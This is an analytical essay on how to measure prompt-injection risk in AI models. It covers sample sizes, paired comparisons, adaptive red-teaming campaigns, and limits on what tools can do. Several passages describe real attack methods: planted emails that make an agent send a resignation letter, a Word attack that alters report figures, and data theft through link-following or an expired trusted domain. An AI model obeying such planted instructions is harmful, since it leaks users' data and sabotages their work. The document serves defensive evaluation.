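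The upper bound from a test with no failures depends on the type of interval and on which trials are counted. In NetInjectBench, Shayoni and colleagues found no unsafe actions in 240 attack trials with the strongest defence in place. They report an upper bound of 1.58%, which is the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval; the exact one-sided bound is 1.24%. But the 240 trials consist of 80 scenarios run on three models, and a company would deploy only one of those models. For a single model, the evidence is 80 trials with no unsafe actions, which gives an exact one-sided bound of 3.7%.

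The defence was also a program that checked each proposed action against a separate approval record, which the attacker could not change. None of the planted instructions had a matching record, so the zero followed from how the program worked. The strength of this defence therefore depends more on keeping the record secure than on the number of trials.

The same calculation applies when a company tests for several harms. If it divides 300 trials equally among five harms, such as leaked prices and altered figures, and no attack succeeds, the result supports an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate for the mixture but only 4.9% for each harm. A 1% bound for each harm requires 299 trials per harm, or 1,495 in all, again with no successful attacks.

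### Comparing two versions

Finding out whether an update has made an assistant safer usually takes far more trials than bounding one version's rate, because both measured rates in the comparison are uncertain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a test can be large enough to bound a rate and still much too small for a comparison.

Suppose the true rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, and the team tests each version on its own set of *n* attacks. The standard error of the measured difference is

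√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*)

The team will accept that the update helped if the measured fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall that large about 5% of the time. The test is one-sided because the team is asking only whether the new version is better.

The team also wants a good chance of noticing a real improvement. That chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. To reach it, the true fall must exceed the threshold by another 0.842 standard errors. The fall of half a point must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

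*n* = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* = 6.183 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

The team needs 3,679 trials for each version, or 7,358 in all. On average, it would see about 37 successful attacks on the old version and 18 on the new one. To test for a rise in the rate as well, the team would need a two-sided test with about 4,670 trials per version.

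The number depends heavily on the starting rate, even when the improvement is always a halving:

| Fall in the true rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 341 |
| 2% to 1% | 1,824 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 18,517 |

The safer an assistant already is, the harder it is to measure further improvement. Larger changes take fewer trials to detect. A fall in the attack success rate from 6% to 2%, for example, can be detected with 294 trials per version.

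### Running both versions on the same cases

A fixed test set lets the team compare two versions of the assistant with fewer cases, because the same attacks can run on both. Some attacks are stronger than others, and a strong one is likely to succeed against both versions. Comparing the versions case by case removes much of this variation. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores, so comparing case by case helps whenever the versions tend to fail on the same cases.

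Only the cases where the two versions disagree show which one is better. Take 20,000 shared cases, of which 200 succeed against the old version and 100 against the new one. These totals are compatible with very different patterns:

| Result of the attack | Versions fail independently | No case gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against both | 1 | 100 |
| Succeeds against the old version only | 199 | 100 |
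| Succeeds against the new version only | 99 | 0 |
| Fails against both | 19,701 | 19,800 |

The new version has 100 fewer failures in both columns. In the left column, that difference comes from 298 disagreements that partly cancel out. There are only 100 disagreements in the right column, and all of them favour the update, which is much stronger evidence.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the sample size for this kind of test. The formula is the one above, except that the sum in square brackets becomes

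*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. If it is zero, the test still needs 3,679 shared cases. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 1,944. The highest correlation possible with these two rates is about 0.71, which occurs when the update fixes half of the successful attacks and makes no case worse. The test then needs 1,231 cases. Pairing can thus reduce the number of trials by up to two-thirds. At such low rates, it also adds almost no cases at worst, since even the least favourable pattern would require only 3,704.

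The real saving will probably fall in between, because randomness in a model's answers adds disagreements that the update did not cause. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Those comparisons tested general ability, where success is common, and the factor may differ for rare attacks.

The usual paired test is McNemar's, published in 1947, which checks whether the disagreements are more lopsided than the tosses of a fair coin would be. One defence in NetInjectBench, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and another blocks the tool for changing network settings. In 34 of the 240 attack trials only the agent with spotlighting took an unsafe action, and in two trials only the agent with the blocked tool did. A fair coin would almost never split 36 tosses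 that unevenly. Blocking the tool also stopped every legitimate change, which a comparison of attack rates does not show.

When attacks are rare, there may be very few disagreements, and the bell curve becomes unreliable again. In the best case above, the 1,231 shared cases would produce about six disagreements. The exact version of McNemar's test requires at least five, all in favour of the update, and the chance of getting them is about 74%, not 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 1,340 cases. Arawjo recommends a less strict variant, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. With this test, four disagreements are enough if all four favour the update, and about 1,100 cases would give an 80% chance of success.

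A team with a fixed test set can calculate the smallest difference it could detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does this for video question answering. Two versions of a system disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, splitting 18 to 17, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power was 8.3 percentage points. For a set of 1,000 attacks with ten disagreements, a one-sided test could detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. A nine-to-one split would meet the 5% threshold, since ten fair coin flips give at least nine heads only 1.1% of the time, while an eight-to-two split would just miss it.

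Standard power calculators can mislead a team planning a paired test. Kotawala tried several on a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, which requires 1,028 shared questions. G*Power and a widely used R package each returned 736 for an unpaired test. A user might naturally multiply that by 1 − ρ, which gives 515, but the 736 applies to each of two separate groups, so the shortcut leaves out half of the variance. Entering the two rates and the correlation directly into the paired formula avoids the mistake.

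### An audit of eight safety suites

Kaur's July 2026 audit applied this kind of arithmetic to eight published suites of safety tests, none of which tests prompt injection. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT consist of direct requests for harmful material, XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, so the results would be the same for any test with as many independent trials.

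Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite, using separate samples for the two versions, and counted how often they detected a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, so even the largest suite would miss the improvement about two times in five. The formula above gives nearly the same range, 15.9% to 59.2%. At a starting rate of 8%, half the suites were large enough to detect a halving of the rate.

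The table covers the five suites that Kaur names. The last two columns follow from the formulas for a clean run.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Not given | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
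| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

A system that fails once in a thousand attempts would therefore pass AdvBench without a failure more often than not. This matters little to a company that can accept a failure rate of 0.5%, but a great deal to one whose assistant will read thousands of outside emails a week. Kaur still sees some value in the suites. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough for a run with no failures to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

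The prompt injection benchmarks are similar in size. If all 629 cases in AgentDojo were independent, an assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would have a 53% chance of completing the test with no successful attacks, and a comparison of two separate samples of that size would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% only 27% of the time. For the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, these probabilities are 35% and 38%. Because many cases in both benchmarks share a task or a goal, they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

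## The case for testing with an attacker who adapts

The calculations above assume that attacks are sampled from a population that stays the same whatever the assistant does. But a real attacker whose email fails can look at the result, guess what stopped the attack and send a different email. An adaptive attacker can be a person or a program. Supporters of adaptive testing want to know whether such an attacker would eventually get through, which a success rate on a fixed list of attacks does not measure.

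### Twelve defences attacked again

In computer security, a defence counts as robust only if strong attackers who know how it works still can't reliably get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to language models. As the title suggests, an attacker can study a defence that is already in place and design an attack to beat it. But the attacks in a fixed test set are usually older than the defence, and its developer may have trained it on them.

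The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The defences worked by adding wording to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering text with a separate model, or running a check that the attacker was assumed not to know about.

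All the attack methods followed the same general cycle of proposing attacks, running them, scoring the results and using the scores to propose better ones. In most of the experiments, programs proposed the attacks. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two of the prompt-wording defences. A search program that adapted its attacks succeeded against both in more than 95% of cases. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

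The search program also did better with information about how a defence worked. One defence, MELON, runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags a possible planted instruction. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with it.

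Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had merely fooled the scoring. Their percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences. They also set no tight limit on computing power, and when their program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much effort a real attack would take. But they show that a defence can let through only 1% or 2% of a fixed set of attacks and still give almost no protection against someone who keeps trying.

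Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Both Anthropic and OpenAI test their models against automated attackers.

### What persistent attackers achieved

Gray Swan's competition, whose results appeared in March 2026, tested leading models instead of add-on defences. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The testing was adaptive because participants could watch a model's response and revise the attack as often as they liked before asking for a verdict.

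Participants' attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. But they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the organisers counted, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. A company that looked only at the rate per attempt would wrongly think Claude Opus 4.5 nearly immune.

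Dziemian and colleagues also plotted successes against attempts. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. For several models the rate increased somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it.

The rerun of 2,679 successful attacks shows that an attacker doesn't always need access to the target. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so none of these attacks had been written for it, yet 16% of them worked on it. Attacks that beat a robust model often work on others too, so an attacker could develop attacks on one such model and use them against a company whose assistant runs on another.

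### Success within *k* attempts

Success within *k* attempts describes a persistent attacker better than the success rate per attempt does. Testers usually calculate success within *k* attempts for each scenario and then average across scenarios.

Suppose testers made *n* independent attempts in a scenario and *s* of them succeeded. To estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, imagine drawing *k* of the recorded attempts at random. The chance that all of them are failures is the number of ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *s* failures, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n* attempts. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimate is

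success within *k* = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. This is because any *k* recorded attempts are as good a sample as *k* new ones. Researchers who test code-writing models call the same formula pass@k.

For two successes in 100 attempts and *k* = 15, most of the factors cancel:

1 − (85 × 84) / (100 × 99) = 27.9%

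The formula requires at least *k* recorded attempts per scenario. Testers should record considerably more than *k*, because with exactly 15 attempts and *k* = 15, each scenario can only score 0% or 100%.

If every scenario is equally vulnerable, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the overall success rate per attempt. If vulnerability varies, this formula can give far too high a figure. Suppose nine of ten scenarios are immune and each attempt in the tenth succeeds 30% of the time. The overall rate is 3%, so the formula gives 36.7% for 15 attempts. The actual average is about 10%, because the attacker almost always succeeds in the vulnerable scenario and never in the others. More attempts cannot raise it above 10%.

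Whenever scenarios differ in vulnerability, the average of their own values is also below the value calculated from their average rate. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* rises, so a scenario with an above-average *p* raises the average less than one equally far below lowers it.

The gap can be very large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts:

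| Attempts | Shortcut from the single-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

These figures fit a simple model in which 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune. Under this model, an attacker would succeed in 34.1% of scenarios within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. Other mixtures would also fit the three figures. But if this model is roughly right, another hundred attempts of the same kind would achieve almost nothing, and an attacker would need a new idea to break into the remaining scenarios.

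Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showed a similar pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The shortcut would give almost 100% for 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards.

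### Results for recent models

The fullest recent figures come from September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results on an enlarged version of Gray Swan's IPI benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates, at 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra.

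The next table shows success within 15 attempts on both versions of the benchmark. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier on Security.

| Model | Earlier set, 1,130 attacks | Enlarged set, about 1,800 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
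| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The enlarged set adds nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks. The attack success rate more than doubled for Claude Opus 5 and rose by about a third for GPT-5.6 Sol. The added scenarios and differences in which safeguards were switched on may explain part of this. Still, the same models looked noticeably weaker after a few months of new attacks, as we would expect if attackers adapt.

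The shortcut overstates the risk here too, though by less. For Claude Opus 5 on the earlier set, a single-attempt rate of 0.2% gives a predicted rate of 3.0% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. On the enlarged set, the predicted rate is 5.8% and the measured rate was 4.8%.

Claude Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.15%. Most of the successful attacks involved operating a computer through its screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. In coding it was 0.3%, and in tool use, the setting most like a retrieval assistant, it was 0.0%. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figures describe the two models combined. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5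 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

"Within 15 attempts" describes a persistent attacker who does not adapt, because Gray Swan chose the benchmark's attacks in advance. To test for adaptation, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks in response to a model's behaviour. OpenAI has built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

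A company choosing between models should be careful with such figures. Sol came last of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's test but first in Gray Swan's, so the ranking depended on the attacker. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so GPT-6 Astra may have scored 0.21% partly because it has learned to resist this particular attacker. Astra improved on Sol by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test and about three on Gray Swan's benchmark.

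### Why a campaign is one trial

A campaign is one attacker's whole effort against one assistant, from the first attempt until the attacker succeeds or gives up. Its attempts are not independent, since each draws on what the earlier ones revealed.

For this reason, the success rate per attempt means little in a campaign. Suppose a tester fails 900 times, finds a working attack on the next attempt and then repeats it 99 times with small changes, always successfully. That is 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 10%. A tester who found the same attack on the same assistant but stopped at the first success would have reported one in 901, or 0.1%.

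Something similar happened in Gray Swan's competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks. The largest group was the 63 near-copies of one template. In four of the groups, a single participant wrote every attack, so the 98 successful attacks in those groups came from four people's ideas.

Testers should therefore count each campaign as one trial that either succeeds or fails. They can also record the number of attempts before the first success, a rough measure of how much effort the attack took. They should then rerun the successful attack several times, because it may have worked by chance. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against one of the more robust models worked again on the same model at least half the time, but not always.

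Counting campaigns makes the sample very small. The exact formula for a clean run still applies, with *n* as the number of independent campaigns:

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if a campaign of 10,000 attempts fails, 95% of similar campaigns could still succeed against the same assistant. Campaigns must be independent, so the teams should not share notes, and five runs of the same program with the same settings count for less than campaigns by five teams.

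### What a failed campaign is worth

An attack campaign can fail because the assistant is secure or because the attacker wasn't good enough. Testers can separate these explanations with a positive control, a system they already know is vulnerable. If the same attacker, with the same time and budget, can't beat the control either, the failure against the real assistant is almost no evidence that the assistant is secure.

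The control also shows how much a failure is worth. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the campaign finds a weakness in an assistant that has one. A campaign against a vulnerable assistant then fails with probability 1 − *d*, while one against a secure assistant always fails, assuming that the judge raises no false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a failed campaign changes the odds that the assistant is vulnerable as follows:

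odds after = odds before × (1 − *d*)

In a selected group of scenarios and defences studied by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together found a successful attack in every case, so all the targets were vulnerable. The search program succeeded in only 69% of them. Suppose a company initially thinks its assistant is 80% likely to be vulnerable, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a search program with this detection rate fails, the odds fall to 4 × 0.31, or 1.24 to 1, and the probability falls to 55%. With a detection rate of 95%, the probability would have fallen to 17%.

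A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the attackers miss most weaknesses. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios, and it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. The humans therefore found at most 13 of every 84 weaknesses that GPT-Red found, or about 15%. If testers with that detection rate found nothing, the company's 80% estimate would fall only to about 77%.

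People did better than the search program in 2025, but in OpenAI's later test a program did much better than people. The later result may exaggerate the program's advantage, since GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and participants had 12 other models to attack. Still, a tester can't assume that either people or programs are the stronger attackers, and a detection rate measured last year may be out of date.

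The detection rate is itself an estimate, and controls are expensive too. If an attacker beats all ten controls, the exact formula puts the detection rate at 74% or more with 95% confidence, not at 100%. The table gives the cautious value for other numbers of controls and the probability that would remain if the company started at 80%:

| Controls beaten | Lower bound on the detection rate | Probability of a weakness after one failed campaign |
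|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 72% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 64% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 51% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 36% |

An easy control makes the attacker look better than they are. Beating a weak model is poor evidence that an attacker could find a flaw in a strong one, as the failure of the Qwen3 VL attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 showed. The simplest control is the company's own assistant with its defences switched off. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported zero successes in 129 scenarios for the version with extra protection, and this result is somewhat more convincing because Anthropic also publishes its browser tests without that protection. A better control would keep the defences on but leave one known gap open, so that the attacker faces the kind of problem the real assistant presents.

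### Cost, repeatability and the generous attacker

Critics of adaptive testing object first that it is expensive. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated method that optimises one short piece of text over 500 steps, sending the model 512 queries at each step. One attack therefore takes 256,000 queries, whereas 299 runs are enough to support a 1% bound on a fixed set. Skilled people are also expensive, and the controls require further campaigns.

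The results are also hard to repeat. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, so a different group might have produced different rates. This makes it difficult to tell whether an update has helped. If eight of ten campaigns succeeded against the old version and four of ten against the new one, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the new version's favour 8.5% of the time. Testers can partly address this by adding every successful attack to a fixed set and rerunning the set after each update, but that can't show whether a new campaign would find other attacks that work.

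The last objection is that the tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Competition participants saw the whole conversation before their planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, not as the frequency of real attacks. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and has many attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

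These are good reasons not to treat a successful campaign as a forecast, but weaker reasons to dismiss it. The competition gave participants more knowledge than a real attacker would have, but their skill and time were limited, and GPT-Red later succeeded against GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than people had. A better attacker with the same information could therefore achieve higher success rates than the participants did.

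How realistic these assumptions about the attacker are also depends on the product. An attacker who wants to get into a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot can buy a subscription, plant emails in their own mailbox and practise for months without anyone at the target company noticing. The researchers who found EchoLeak spent about three months on it. An assistant that a company built for itself, with private tools and an unpublished prompt, is harder to practise against, although attacks developed on other models may still work. The company could reasonably test such an assistant with one campaign in which the attackers know everything and another in which they know only what an outsider could find out.

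## The case against releasing on a success rate

A fixed test set and an attack campaign both produce a success rate. Supporters of the third view think neither rate is enough to justify releasing an assistant that could cause harm. They prefer to assume that some attack will succeed and to limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

### Why one success may be enough

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who helped coin the term "prompt injection", distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. Willison has since said the same of 99%, arguing that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one that does.

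A success rate is an average over many attacks, but an attacker can choose which one to send. Suppose testers try 1,000 wordings, of which 999 never work and one always does. The attack success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can email it to every employee and succeed every time. If the company blocks that wording, the attacker can try variations of it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and warns that attackers have infinite ways to rephrase an attack that a filter blocks. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which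 keep what a visitor types separate from the commands. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

Two weeks later OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the agent in its web browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

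Neither statement rules out release. OpenAI had already released Atlas and wanted to make attacks harder and more expensive. David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider doing without a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. Willison comes closest to the strict view that a low success rate can't make up for dangerous access.

### Five months of fixes to Copilot for Word

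Måløy's dealings with Microsoft over the self-copying Word attack show how rewording works in practice. The dates come from Måløy and, for the last row, from The Hacker News.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases the first fix with a new editing feature |
| 9 April | The original wording no longer works, but a new version that changes financial figures does |
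| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | The full attack, reworded, works on the still newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack class still working |

A company that tested only the original wording would have considered the problem solved on 9 April, the same day that Måløy got a different version of the attack through. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes a passage of the disclosure in which Måløy credits each fix with blocking the specific attacks he had reported, so that he had to alter them. But the underlying weakness remained when the wording or the requested action changed.

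Måløy also doubts that a filter could solve the problem. A model has to read a document to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the document may have influenced the judgement. According to iTnews's summary of his argument, putting a separate detector in front of the assistant only moves the problem to the detector, because the detector would have to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

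The Copilot case is good evidence that blocking known wordings doesn't remove a weakness. It is weaker evidence about how hard the attack had become, because the timeline gives dates but not the number of attempts each new version took. It also comes from one researcher and one product. The July fix was a newer model, not a restriction on what Copilot could write into a draft, so the case can't show whether such a restriction would have worked.

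### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

David C suggests thinking of a language model as a "confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. If the model can call tools, the worst outcome of an attack is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. The most important protections are therefore ordinary software rules that restrict the assistant's actions whatever the model outputs.

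OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company's software caps the amount the worker can pay out. Suppose an assistant can issue at most ten refunds a day of up to $50 each. An attacker who controls it completely can take at most $500 a day, and the company can calculate this limit without measuring a success rate.

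Stolen information is harder to cap, because a single leak may be enough to do the damage. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes the three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For the purchasing employee's assistant, the choices might look like this:

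| Condition | Example | How to remove it | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Contracts and price limits | Search only material that suppliers may see | Comparing an offer with past contracts |
| Untrusted content | Supplier emails and files | Keep outsiders' text out of the index | Answers about what suppliers offered |
| Outside communication | Web requests, images, sent emails | Block all traffic to outside servers | Live web search and automatic replies |

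Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts this communication. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just opened a supplier's email could then do only what the company would let the supplier do. This restriction would get in the way of some ordinary work. An employee who wants to know whether a new offer beats last year's contract needs an assistant that can read both, but the assistant could lose access to the contract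 once it reads the offer.

Removing one of Willison's conditions also protects only against data theft. The Word attack halved the figures in a report without sending anything outside the company, so blocking outside traffic would not have stopped it. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong in Lockdown Mode. A company worried about altered figures needs a different safeguard, such as a program that compares every number in a draft with the source files.

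### What testing is for on this view

Even if supporters of limits don't base the release decision on a success rate, one reason for them to test is to find attacks that nobody had thought of. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, letting it try each attack in a simulator and study the agent's reasoning before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the discoveries to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it then released to all Atlas users. A single working attack is enough to start such a repair, however many attempts it took to find.

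Another reason to test is to catch old faults that return, by rerunning past attacks after each update. If all the attacks fail, the testers know that those wordings fail, but on this view they shouldn't conclude much more.

The most important tests check the limits on what the assistant's tools can do. Testers can skip the injection and assume it has already worked. They give the tools the attacker's orders directly, for example to load an image whose web address contains a confidential price, and watch whether a request reaches a server they control. This tests the limits separately from whether the model follows injected instructions. A fixed limit should treat the same request the same way every time, so testers learn more from trying 50 different ways to send data out than from trying one way 50 times. Any request that gets through reveals a fault to repair, however low the success rate.

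David C adds monitoring after release. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them while they are still practising. This weakens the argument that an attacker needs only one success. Monitoring helps in this way only if attackers practise on the company's own system rather than on a private copy of the same product.

### Limits also fail

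The most direct reply to this view is that the limits have holes too. Willison has collected many examples:

- Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them.
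- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only an approved list of sites. The list included Anthropic's own servers, so an attack could make the assistant upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- Salesforce's assistant could load images only from trusted addresses, one of which had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data.

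One of ReLeak's routes out of Copilot ran through a tool that was supposed to have no access to the outside network.

Asking the user to approve risky actions may be an even weaker limit. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming assistant that asked permission before acting. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software checks the actions instead, would have blocked 89% but still let about one in nine through.

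These failures show that a company can't just declare its assistant contained, but limits on what an assistant can do are still easier to verify than a model's resistance to persuasion. Anthropic closed the alphabet hole by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had opened, and a tester can confirm that change with a few requests. No such check could confirm that a model will resist every rewording of an email. Testers may still have missed other ways out, and failing to find one is weak evidence if the people or programs searching weren't good at it.

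### Assistants that need all three conditions

Another reply is that removing a condition often removes the reason for having the assistant. Companies buy retrieval assistants to combine internal files with what customers and suppliers send, so private data and untrusted content are usually both present. That leaves outside communication as the condition to remove, but many useful tasks involve sending an email or looking something up on the web. OpenAI acknowledges that its Lockdown Mode disables or limits some useful features, and doesn't consider it necessary for most users. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk because of who they are or the data they work with.

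For everyone else, the company has to rely partly on the model and the software around it, and both have improved. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 720 attacks in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the 720 attempts are independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.42%. If attempts within a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 72 trials and the bound is 4.1%.

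Willison hopes Anthropic is right but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that auto mode might miss, in which the instructions for testing a piece of software include a step that downloads a malicious program but looks like a routine command to the reviewing software. He responded to the result by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

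Design limits alone may also not help buyers choose between products. Two assistants can have the same tools and restrictions but run on models whose resistance to attack differs as widely as that of the models on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company that knows some attacks will succeed still has good reason to prefer fewer successes, especially for harms that its limits don't prevent, such as misleading answers. The Decoder also reports that, without the extra safeguards, browser attacks had a success rate of 0.93% against Sonnet 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5, so a buyer can't assume that the larger model is safer.

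### What the two sides share

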